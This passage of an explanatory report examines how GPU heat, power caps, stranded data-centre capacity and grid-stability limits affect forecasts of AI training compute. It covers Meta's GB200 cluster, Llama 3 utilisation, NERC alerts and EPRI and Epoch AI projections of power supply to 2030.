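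GPT-3 training lost efficiency because one layer was a larger share of each stage's work. A cool stage with 21 layers keeps up with a hot stage of 20 if its GPUs are 5% faster, but a cool stage with 13 layers must be more than 8% faster to keep up with a hot stage of 12. If the cool GPUs were 6% faster, the change would make Llama training 1% faster and GPT-3 training 2% slower. The measured changes were larger, and the paper reports efficiency, which may also reflect energy use, so this example explains the direction of the changes better than their size.

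Letting GPUs exchange data without pausing their calculations saves time, but it raised peak temperatures in every arrangement the researchers compared. In some long pipelines, such as one with 16 stages for GPT-3, throttling cancelled much of the benefit or made training slower.

### How one hot GPU slows the others

A straggler is a slow processor that makes the others in a synchronised job wait. The Georgia Tech researchers saw an extreme case when a power failure in one server made its GPUs more than four times slower and disrupted the whole training run. If one of four servers runs at a quarter of its normal speed, the cluster's average speed falls by only 19%, but a synchronised job with equal shares of work can lose 75% of its speed because the other three servers have to wait.

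Heat usually causes smaller delays, which can spread in a less obvious way. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, studied two servers, each with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, by training language models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They mainly used a method that stores part of every layer on each GPU. Each GPU must collect the rest of a layer from the others before using it, and it collects the next layer while still computing the current one.

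A single hot GPU then slows the others as follows:

1. All eight GPUs start a training step together.
2. The cool GPUs finish their calculations sooner, so they get further ahead of the hot one with each layer.
3. They start collecting data for the next layer early, but the exchange can't finish until the hot GPU joins in. While they wait, the unfinished exchange takes up part of their circuits and memory bandwidth, which slows the calculations they are doing at the same time. Their lead stops growing when this loss equals the advantage of being cooler.
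4. At the end of the step they wait for the hot GPU to finish, and the next step begins in the same way.

In one profile of four GPUs, the hottest GPU's temperature was about 16% higher than the coolest's, and the fastest GPU's clock speed was about 6% higher than the slowest's. When every GPU had the same amount of communication during a calculation, the hottest took 5 to 10% longer. But when the amount differed, the hottest could be 1.5 times as fast as the others because it had less communication to handle while calculating. An engineer who looked only at those calculations might blame the wrong GPU for the slowdown.

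Kurzynski and colleagues wrote a program that measures how far ahead each GPU is and adjusts the GPUs' power caps until they run at similar speeds. They tried it in three ways.

| Change | Total GPU power | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the caps of the cool GPUs | 4% lower | unchanged |
| Move power from cool GPUs to hot ones | unchanged | 3% higher |
| Also give the GPUs power that the CPUs weren't using | 3% higher | 4% higher |

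The last method raised speed by 6%, the largest gain in the study, when each GPU was initially capped at 550 watts. The researchers' model had predicted gains of 6% and 10% for the second and third methods, about twice what they measured. The first method also saved about as much power on a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers needed to tune the caps only twice in three months, so the temperature differences seem to be stable.

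These gains measure the loss from uneven heat. If all eight GPUs were equally hot, they would all throttle, but the program would have no imbalance to correct. The study covers only single servers, and one author works for AMD.

Larger jobs are more likely to include a straggler. Suppose one server in a hundred has a GPU that is 5% slow. A job on eight servers has a 92% chance of avoiding them, but a job on a thousand will almost certainly include some. One straggler slows the whole job by 5%, and a second equally slow one adds little or nothing. The loss grows with the size of the job only if larger clusters contain even slower chips.

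### Phones and edge devices

A small device can have enough electricity to run at top speed but be unable to shed the heat. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) put an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, in a chamber heated to 48°C. The device ran a language model with 8 billion parameters for 150 minutes. Its GPU's clock speed first fell after 22 minutes, when the hottest part of the chip had reached nearly 99°C. After 45 minutes, the wait for the first token of an answer was up to 2.4 times as long as normal, while the time for each later token was up to 1.11 times as long.

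This difference fits the formula above, because reading the prompt takes much more arithmetic per byte than generating the answer. The CPU also slowed down, which may have lengthened the wait for the first token. In another test, Lu and colleagues ran a larger model with their own control software. Raising the chamber temperature from 30°C to 70°C increased the wait for the first token by 53% and the time per later token by 74%. Generation may have slowed more in that test because the software also changes the memory's clock speed. A memory-limited program keeps its speed under throttling only if the device doesn't slow its memory.

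Phones can lose even more speed. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens per second and settled at 24, a 41.5% drop. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled 15% below its peak.

These losses take time to appear. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) found that half the loss of speed came in the first six minutes, but the phone took 32 to 38 minutes to come within 5% of its final speed. A five-minute test of such a device would therefore overstate the speed it can sustain. Adding a three-second pause to every training step cut the calculation time from 5.2 seconds to 3.6, but the whole step then took 6.6 seconds, so the phone did less work overall.

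### How much to deduct

The server experiments support only a small deduction for heat. Kurzynski and colleagues recovered 3 to 6% of speed by correcting uneven temperatures, and the best heat-aware pipeline gained 4%. They also cite an older study in which overheating slowed complete programs by 3 to 4% but some narrow tests by more than half. A deduction of 5% is reasonable for a forecast that starts from a short test on cool servers, and 10% would be generous. If computing speed doubles every year, deducting 5% delays the predicted date by about four weeks, and deducting 10% delays it by about eight. Utilisation measured over months on a working cluster already includes this loss.

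Even these percentages may not apply to new data centres. The Georgia Tech clusters used air cooling, and liquid cooling should reduce the difference between front and rear GPUs, though other differences would remain. Ujeniya and colleagues, for example, found one H200 whose memory consistently drew about 10% more power than the others' memory. However, none of the server experiments followed a cluster through a summer or measured how dust and ageing affect its cooling, and the largest used only 64 GPUs.

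A power cap can slow computing more than heat does. If an electricity shortage forced a developer to cut GPU power by 30%, dense training would lose about 17 to 24% of its speed, equal to three to five months of growth at a doubling per year. The developer might recover some of this by installing more GPUs, so the best cap depends on the whole site. The loss is a one-off correction to a forecast unless the developer has to lower the cap again every year. Yearly cuts couldn't continue for long, because the Blackwell cards lost two thirds of their speed on single requests at half their rated power.

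Forecasts of text generation mainly need correcting for memory limits. A GPU that serves one user at a time can use at most about 0.5% of its peak arithmetic capacity, however much power it receives. A forecaster who multiplies future electricity supply by the utilisation of a training run will therefore overestimate operations if much of that electricity goes to generating text in small batches.

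## Measurements from working AI clusters

A data centre with a fixed power supply can run fewer GPUs at full power or more at reduced power. Meta faced this choice with its cluster of about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. In May 2026, Ardestani and colleagues at Meta published the calculation behind the company's decision and measurements from the finished site. They consider power scarcer than GPUs, so they wanted the most computing per watt, even if each GPU ran below its top speed.

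### The site's power

The cluster fills five buildings. Each has four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, so 60 switchboards supply the whole site. Meta has traditionally allowed 2.5 megawatts of computing equipment per switchboard, which gives the 150 megawatts in the paper.

Each switchboard in this cluster can carry about 3 megawatts, of which the planners assigned 2.7 to computing equipment and 0.3 to cooling. The 60 switchboards together can carry about 180 megawatts, or 2,170 watts per GPU. Using 150 megawatts as the site's power gives 1,800 watts per GPU. A forecaster who starts from the size of a grid connection needs the 2,170-watt figure.

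### Choosing a power limit

Let p be the power limit of each GPU, f(p) its speed at that limit and g(p) its all-in power, including its share of the other equipment. A budget of P watts can run P / g(p) GPUs, so:

cluster throughput = P × f(p) / g(p)

P is fixed, so the best limit is the one that maximises f(p) / g(p), the speed per watt of all-in power.

Raising the GPU power limit p increases throughput only while GPU speed f grows by a larger percentage than all-in power g. If p is 1,000 watts and the other equipment uses 500 watts per GPU, another 10 watts raise all-in power by 0.67%, so they are worthwhile if they make the GPU more than 0.67% faster. If the other equipment used no power, the same 10 watts would have to make the GPU more than 1% faster. The best limit is therefore higher when the other equipment uses more power.

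Meta had to choose its power limit before it had the GPUs, so its engineers simulated large training jobs. The table shows their results relative to those at 1,200 watts, the highest limit. The number of GPUs is cluster throughput divided by speed per GPU.

| GPU power limit | Speed per GPU | GPUs on the same power | Cluster throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 115% | 109% |
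| 900 W | 88% | 120% | 106% |

Lowering the GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts is a 17% cut, but it reduces the GPU's all-in power by only about 13%, because the other equipment draws as much as before. The site can then run 15% more GPUs, each 5% slower, which raises total throughput by 9%. Cutting another 100 watts allows 5% more GPUs but makes each 7% slower, so total throughput falls.

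Memory bandwidth helps explain why speed falls faster below 1,000 watts. The GB200's bandwidth is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% lower at 800. Any reduction in the power limit can slow arithmetic, but only in calculations that do more than about 1,500 operations per byte read.

### From the plan to the working cluster

Meta planned for 960 watts per GPU, 80% of the maximum. The simulated optimum was about 1,000 watts, but throughput changes very little near that point. Meta also compared the new GPUs with H100s at the same site power of 150 megawatts. The last row of the table is the site's power divided by the number of GPUs.

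| | H100 at 700 W | GB200 at 960 W | GB200 at 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 108,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| Speed per GPU (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Cluster throughput (H100s = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Site power per GPU | 1,390 W | 1,740 W | 2,030 W |

The 1.9-fold gain is a planning estimate and may be slightly high. Because of limits in the network switches, Meta installed 83,000 GPUs instead of 86,000, which lowers the gain to 1.84. The paper's own power budget per rack would also allow about 116,000 H100s, not 108,000. With both changes, the gain is 1.7.

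Forecasters can use this comparison to estimate growth, because it shows how much more a site can compute on the same power after replacing one generation of GPUs with the next. H100s reached customers in late 2022 and GB200s around the start of 2025. A 1.7- to 1.9-fold gain over that period implies a doubling about every two and a half to three years, close to Koomey's later trend.

After installing the GPUs, Meta's engineers checked how much power the racks drew. Each rack's power supply reports its own draw, but these readings were too high compared with measurements from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings came closest to the panel sensors' measurements. By that measure, a rack running a test model at 1,020 watts per GPU matched its planned power budget. Meta therefore raised the limit per GPU from 960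 to 1,020 watts, which made the expected workloads 2 to 3% faster.

Ardestani and colleagues attribute about 10% more throughput to limiting GPUs to 960 watts instead of 1,200, about 2% to raising that limit to 1,020 watts, and another 2% to automatic power management. Together these gains compound to about 14%, which equals ten weeks of growth at a doubling per year, and an operator can make the gain only once. The two smaller gains come from tuning the working cluster, but the 10% is a projection, because Meta never built the alternative with 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts.

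### Stranded power

Stranded power is power that a site has paid for but can't use, because one part of its distribution network has reached its limit. At Meta's site, electricity flows from the main switchboards through smaller switchboards and panels to the racks, and each device has its own limit. The planners could not spread the load evenly, because GPU racks, network racks and storage racks need different amounts of power and the network restricts where each can go.

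Ardestani and colleagues compared each main switchboard's capacity with the power they had planned for its racks. The average switchboard had about 160 kilowatts to spare, but 13% of them had less than 50. Across 60 switchboards, the spare capacity adds up to 9.6 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 more GPUs if it were all in one place.

A synchronised job can't make full use of this spare power. Each main switchboard feeds about 1,380 GPUs on average, so 160 kilowatts would let every GPU draw another 116 watts. A switchboard with 50 kilowatts to spare can give its GPUs only 36 watts more, and the other GPUs in the job would still have to wait for them even if they got a larger increase themselves. Meta can move some of the supporting equipment to emptier switchboards, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying much of the optical fibre.

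The paper puts the share of stranded power at 5 to 10%. Utilisation doesn't include this loss because it counts only installed GPUs. A forecaster who estimates the number of GPUs by dividing a site's full power by an ideal all-in power per GPU should therefore deduct the loss separately. Dividing the site's full power by the number of installed GPUs gives a power per GPU that already includes it.

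### Hot days and stragglers

Cooling draws power from the same main switchboards as the computers. In the first ten months of 2025, the cooling load on one switchboard rose in summer and sometimes briefly exceeded the planned amount. If cooling needed 400 kilowatts instead of 300, for example, the computers might have to run on 100 kilowatts less, or about 4% of their 2.7 megawatts. Such peaks are too short to reduce a year's computing much, unless the operator reserves that extra power for cooling all year.

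Meta uses software called Dimmer to keep each power distribution device within its power limit. Dimmer reads a device's power every second and averages it over seven seconds. When the average approaches 97% of the limit, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs that the device feeds. Averaging over seven seconds is safe because circuit breakers react slowly to moderate overloads. A main switchboard can carry 1.2 times its rated power for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips.

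Cutting power by the same amount on every GPU in a job slows the job least. Suppose a job on 1,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts each must use 20 kilowatts less. Cutting 20 watts from each GPU would slow the job by about 0.5%, if speed falls steadily over the first 200 watts of cuts on the simulated curve. Cutting 200 watts from each of 100 GPUs would slow the whole job by 5%, because the other 900 would have to wait for the slower ones.

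Different jobs can share a switchboard, so Dimmer also takes power from smaller jobs before larger ones. In one test, the engineers cut a device's power limit by 22% and started a demanding high-priority job on some of its servers. Dimmer reduced the average power of the lower-priority servers by about 7% and restored their normal limit six minutes after the demanding job ended.

### Llama 3's utilisation and daily cycle

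Meta earlier trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 H100s running at their full 700 watts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. Utilisation was lower on the larger number because Meta kept the amount of text per training step the same, so each GPU had less work between exchanges of data. It was 38% in a later stage that used much longer passages of text.

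The Llama 3 job had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days but spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives about 37% of peak over the whole period, compared with 14% for the Beam run. Differences in model design probably explain much of the gap, because Llama 3 is a dense model, which gives the GPUs large, regular calculations, while Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. A forecaster who applied Llama 3's utilisation to a run like Beam's would overestimate the work done by a factor of 2.6.

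Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Meta attributed this to higher midday temperatures, which affected the GPUs' automatic control of voltage and clock speed. This is a rare measurement of outdoor heat slowing a large working cluster. Even if the job had run 2% slower all day, the loss would push back the dates in a forecast based on annual doubling by only about 11 days.

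### Why training makes power demand swing

In synchronised training, all the GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Calculating takes much more power than communicating, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds. With a drop that large, a job on 50,000 GPUs would swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The paper names Llama 3 as a job of this size, but Llama 3 used only a third as many GPUs, so its swing would have been about 9 megawatts.

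Many dips are shallower than this, because GPUs still do some work while they communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of 30% in each training step in its simulations. Deeper drops can occur when a job stops, fails or pauses to save its progress.

Ordinary electricity demand is much smoother than a training cluster's. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that even on a hot day, millions of air conditioners switch on and off at different moments, so their total demand changes slowly. In a training cluster, the power draw of tens of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together, so the swings add up.

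### What the swings can do to a grid

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. When demand suddenly falls, the turbines push the generators harder than the remaining load resists, so the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Jensen and colleagues say even fast gas turbines can change their output by only 10 to 20 megawatts per minute. At that rate, a turbine would need one and a half to three minutes to follow a 28-megawatt drop in demand, and by then the GPUs would have returned to full power.

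A single 28-megawatt swing is small for a grid that supplies tens of thousands of megawatts, but repeated swings are more dangerous. Groups of generators in different regions naturally swing against one another, like weights joined by springs. If a cluster's demand rises and falls at the same frequency, each cycle adds to the motion, an effect called resonance. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200-megawatt oscillation that reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes.

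Chaudhary and colleagues calculate how large a cluster a grid can tolerate. In their model, the grid's response depends on the size of the swing ΔP, its frequency f, the grid's natural frequency f₀ and the damping ratio ζ, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away:

frequency deviation ∝ ΔP × f / √((f₀² − f²)² + (2ζf₀f)²)

When f equals f₀, the first term under the root is zero and only damping limits the response. In a standard model of the New England grid, f₀ is 0.6 hertz, so the most dangerous training step lasts 1.67 seconds. With a damping ratio of 3%, a cluster of more than 66,900 H100s would push the grid's frequency more than the chosen limit of 0.05 hertz from its normal value. At 5% damping, the maximum cluster size is 111,500.

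Lengthening the training step from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds cuts the deviation from a 100,000-GPU cluster 7.4-fold, without any new hardware. A developer can do this by processing more data in each step, although this may affect training speed. The calculation assumes that every GPU drops from full power to idle, so it overstates the danger from shallower dips. However, the maximum number of GPUs is inversely proportional to each GPU's power swing. If a newer GPU's power varied by 800 watts instead of the H100's 600, the maximum would fall from 66,900 to about 50,000.

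Ko and Zhu simulated seven data centres of 1 gigawatt each on a simplified model of the western North American grid, with a fifth of each site's load fluctuating. The grid's frequency swung over a range of about 0.2 hertz, as wide as the normal band of 59.9 to 60.1 hertz that Jensen and colleagues give. Halving the generators' inertia (their resistance to changes in speed) widened the range to more than 0.4 hertz. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources lowered inertia even more, but it made the swings smaller than in the original grid because it removed a natural oscillation near 1 hertz.

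Those results are probably too pessimistic for a real grid, because Ko and Zhu's model already had unstable oscillations before they added any fluctuating load. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues began with a stable grid in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). In a small model with a weak connection, a data centre's power draw could swing by 70 megawatts either side of its average without causing instability, but at 80 megawatts the voltage oscillations grew until the simulation failed. With a stronger connection, the oscillations stayed within bounds.

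Another test used a larger grid model with two data centres in the same area. The voltage oscillation was roughly double what one data centre caused when their power draw rose and fell together, but only about 3% of it when they were half a cycle apart. Operators could in theory use this cancellation to protect the grid, but they would have to keep two separate training jobs in the same rhythm for weeks.

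### Sudden disconnections

Data centres can also disturb a grid by disconnecting from it. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to disconnect within seconds, more than 50 times the 28-megawatt swing above. Smoothing the GPUs' power would not have prevented this loss, because the line fault triggered it rather than swings in a training job's power use. The Texas grid operator has estimated that losing 2,000 to 2,600 megawatts at once could destabilise its whole grid, according to Jensen and colleagues.

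The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees grid reliability in the United States and much of Canada. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes large load reductions and significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports several events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disappeared within seconds. NERC (2026) wrote in April that planning studies had failed to predict such losses.

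### Smoothing the swings

Meta smooths out the power swings of training by keeping its GPUs busy with useless calculations whenever training pauses. A small program runs continuously on every GPU and uses only data held in the processor's registers, so it doesn't compete with training for memory. It also times its own instructions and stops using the arithmetic units if training's need for them slows those instructions down. The program can draw almost 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed these swings across the cluster while slowing applications by less than 3%.

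Dummy computation also wastes electricity. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 80% of the time and 200 watts for the rest, an average of 840. Filling the dips raises the average to 1,000 watts, an increase of 19%. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $140 per GPU each year, while losing 3% of the use of a $30,000 GPU over five years costs $180 a year. Peak demand doesn't change, so the site can still run the same number of GPUs.

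In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA consider using dummy work, controls built into the GPU, and batteries to stabilize power. They tested their methods on real hardware and in Microsoft's power simulator. NVIDIA lists three of the GPU controls on its GB200. A ramp rate limits how fast the GPU's power can change, a minimum power floor stops it from falling too far, and a stop-delay timer keeps it up for a while after work stops. The floor and timer waste energy, much as dummy work does, and a slow ramp can delay the return to full speed.

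Batteries can store the surplus energy. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with an electrical filter. The filter removes the fastest changes in power and the battery handles the slower ones, so an 80% drop in the rack's power reaches the grid as a decline over 30 seconds or more. The system needs no changes to the training software, and its sensors trigger the battery directly. Batteries triggered by software can respond too late, because a rack's monitoring system may take up to a second to detect a change.

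The battery needs to store only a little energy. If a 100-kilowatt rack drops to 20 kilowatts and the grid's supply falls evenly over 30 seconds, the battery absorbs 0.33 kilowatt-hours. But it must accept up to 80 kilowatts at once and work constantly. In the test power trace, the largest dips came every 22 seconds, which would mean about 1.4 million charging cycles a year, though mostly shallow ones. Separate software manages the battery's charge to slow its ageing.

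An operator could instead install one large battery for the whole site. Jensen and colleagues object that this costs more at the start, because the operator has to size the battery for the full site before all the racks arrive. It also leaves the wiring inside the building exposed to the swings. They have an interest in favouring their own design, and a 10-kilowatt prototype is weak evidence of how well that design would work in a rack of more than 100 kilowatts.

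| Remedy | Computing lost | Electricity wasted | New equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | under 3% at Meta | up to the full depth of every dip | none |
| GPU power floors and ramp limits | some, if the return to full speed is slow | the dips below the floor | GPUs with these controls |
| Rack batteries | little or none | charging losses | a battery and converter for each rack |
| Site battery | little or none | charging losses | one large battery, bought early |
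| Different training-step length | depends on the job | none | none |

### The regulator's response

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), issued on 4 May, is an alert at the highest of NERC's three levels. Responses to an earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. The new alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting detailed models of how each data centre behaves, studying which sudden losses of load would cause trouble, testing new sites before they enter service and installing recorders to capture disturbances.

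The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert doesn't require them to carry out the actions. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, NERC plans to write reliability standards by the end of 2026, which could become binding in 2027 if the US energy regulator approves them.

If the new standards require data centres to smooth their demand, Meta's experience suggests a one-off loss of less than 3% of throughput. Refused or delayed grid connections would matter more to a long-range forecast, because they would slow the growth of the power supply. Jensen and colleagues report that some data-centre projects have already failed to win approval because training could cause instability.

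## Surveys and projections of power supply to 2030

If developers want more computation than better chips and longer training runs can provide, they need more power. Forecasters can therefore estimate future power demand from trends in computation, chip efficiency and run length, then ask whether utilities and builders can meet it in time.

### How a power projection works

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) applies this method to the largest training runs. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for the electricity industry, and it hired Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, to do the analysis. The growth rates combine as follows:

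growth in power = growth in computation / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

In recent years computation has grown about 4-fold a year, chip efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.26-fold. From these rates, the formula gives power growth of 2.27-fold a year, close to the actual 2.2-fold growth for the largest runs.

| Quantity | Past growth per year | Assumed or projected growth to 2030 |
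|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold (range 3.6 to 4.9) |
| Energy efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold (range 2.2 to 2.9) |

The lower efficiency figure, 33%, is the average of two past trends. The higher figure adds one doubling, spread over five years, for a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. A developer who moved from an H100 to NVIDIA's Rubin would gain 52 to 62% a year in peak efficiency over about four years if they also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but only 5 to 12% a year if they stayed with 16-bit numbers.

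EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow more slowly because many already last about 100 days. If run length grew 15% a year, it would reach 200 days by 2030. A run longer than 14 or 15 months makes little sense because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. If runs stop getting longer, developers will need more power to keep computation growing at the same rate. They might instead accept slower growth in computation, which EPRI treats as a major uncertainty.

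The projection starts from a trend line that stood at about 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth at the middle rate of 2.6-fold a year gives 9.5 gigawatts, while the low rate of 2.2-fold gives 4 and the high rate of 2.9-fold gives 16. The largest actual run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, had already used a 150-megawatt site. A separate Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found slower growth, with power doubling every year, but projected a similar 9 gigawatts for the largest machine in 2030.

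In the middle of these ranges, computation grows about 1,300-fold in five years. Efficiency accounts for a factor of 5.8 and longer runs for a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of about 112 for power, or two thirds of the doublings. EPRI did not model whether anyone could deliver that much electricity, and Epoch AI warns in its summary that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

### From one training run to the whole industry

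EPRI projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from a total of about 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 in 2030. It assumed 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and extended the trend in several ways.

| Basis of the projection | Assumed growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed NVIDIA computing, adjusted for efficiency | 64% in power | 60 GW |
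| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% in power | 70 GW |
| Cloud companies' spending keeps its 2025 growth rate | 40% in spending | 50 GW |
| Cloud companies' spending grows slowly | 5% in spending | 30 GW |

The "more than 50" figure depends on investment continuing to grow quickly. In the last row, spending stays almost flat and US capacity still grows sixfold, because even the 2025 level of spending pays for about 10 gigawatts a year worldwide.

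The starting figure now looks too low. Epoch AI's summary page *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, whereas growth of 64% from 10 gigawatts at the start of that year would have given only 16. If half of the 30 gigawatts were in the United States, American capacity could reach 50 gigawatts by the start of 2030 by growing 35% a year.

### The 2024 feasibility study

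A year before the EPRI projection, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints, including power supply, would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Constraint | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
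|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication and calculation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study judged that power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

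To find how much power such a run needs, the study started from Llama 3, whose 16,000 GPUs needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit numbers by 2 and a longer run by 3, a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama 3's power, or 6 gigawatts.

For linked sites, the study assumed that the capacity of all data centres in the United States would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 gigawatts in 2030. Ordinary data centres would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. One company might control a third of that and use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

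The 30 gigawatts left for AI is a small difference between two large numbers, so it changes a lot with the assumed growth rate. It would be about 11 gigawatts at 10% annual growth and about 59 at 20%. This helps explain the study's wide range for linked sites, from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

Linking distant sites also requires fast communication, because all the sites must exchange their updates to the model after each training step. The signal delay for one exchange is about 0.11 seconds around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single modern network switch would take about 5 seconds, but operators can install many switches side by side. Epoch AI therefore expected communication to be a smaller obstacle than power. Google has already trained models across several metropolitan areas, according to EPRI.

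### The largest sites in 2026

The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, between EPRI's past rate of 2.2 and its middle projection of 2.6. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest, and Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the site's capacity at about 946 megawatts. EPRI's trend line would put the largest training run that month at 300 to 470 megawatts, so a developer with the whole site would have more power than such a run needs.

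Colossus 2 has almost reached the bottom of the 2024 study's range for one site, more than three years early. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 gigawatts around September 2028 and 15 gigawatts at the start of 2030. According to the study, a local power supply is unlikely to support more than 10 gigawatts, so either the record will grow more slowly or developers will have to link sites. Epoch AI describes a 2025 design for a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

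Some large projects are behind their original schedules. In 2025, EPRI listed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as reaching 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. According to Epoch AI, 0.3 gigawatts were operating there in April 2026. Epoch AI still projected more than 9 gigawatts across all of Stargate's US sites by 2029.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Divided by the growth in power, this gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, in the middle of EPRI's range. If training runs also get 10 to 20% longer each year, the computation in the largest single-site run can grow 3.6- to 3.9-fold a year, which is at the low end of EPRI's range for training computation. Growth of 4.2-fold a year would need linked sites, better utilisation or a larger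 gain in efficiency.

Developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train their newest models, but it can be estimated from site capacity. A site on the seven-month trend would have had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s in June 2026. Running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Extending EPRI's trend from Grok 3 gives 2.7 × 10²⁷ for the same month. If training computation grows 3.6- to 3.9-fold a year from the lower figure, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations around the start of 2030, so the run that Epoch AI in 2024 judged feasible is still roughly on schedule.

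### How many projects are late

The best-known survey of delays is *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published in February 2026 by Sightline Climate, a market intelligence company. It covers 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts, announced since 2024 and totalling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no visible progress, although such sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed. From these figures, Wang estimated that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 could be late.

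Later articles often applied this estimate to the United States, but Utility Dive (2026) gives it as a share of global capacity. Latitude Media (2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as the causes, and adds that a quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get their power.

Wang's estimate may even be too low, given her own data. If 50% of capacity were delayed, 8 gigawatts would still come online, so 3 of the 11 gigawatts without visible construction would have to open within ten months. If 30% were delayed, more than 6 would have to. For her estimate to be right, either many developers can build much faster than usual, or the survey missed construction that had already started.

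Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that the database behind that claim missed a lot of construction. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database built from local filings and satellite images. By their count, two cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Over six months, their forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and their forecast for rented space changed by less than 5%.

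Both sides expect many of the announced projects to miss 2026, but they disagree about whether those projects belonged in a 2026 forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus. Its developer announced that 300 megawatts would be ready in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. Forecasters who count such projects will find much larger delays than those who leave them out. The SemiAnalysis figures fit that explanation, but outsiders can't check the full database.

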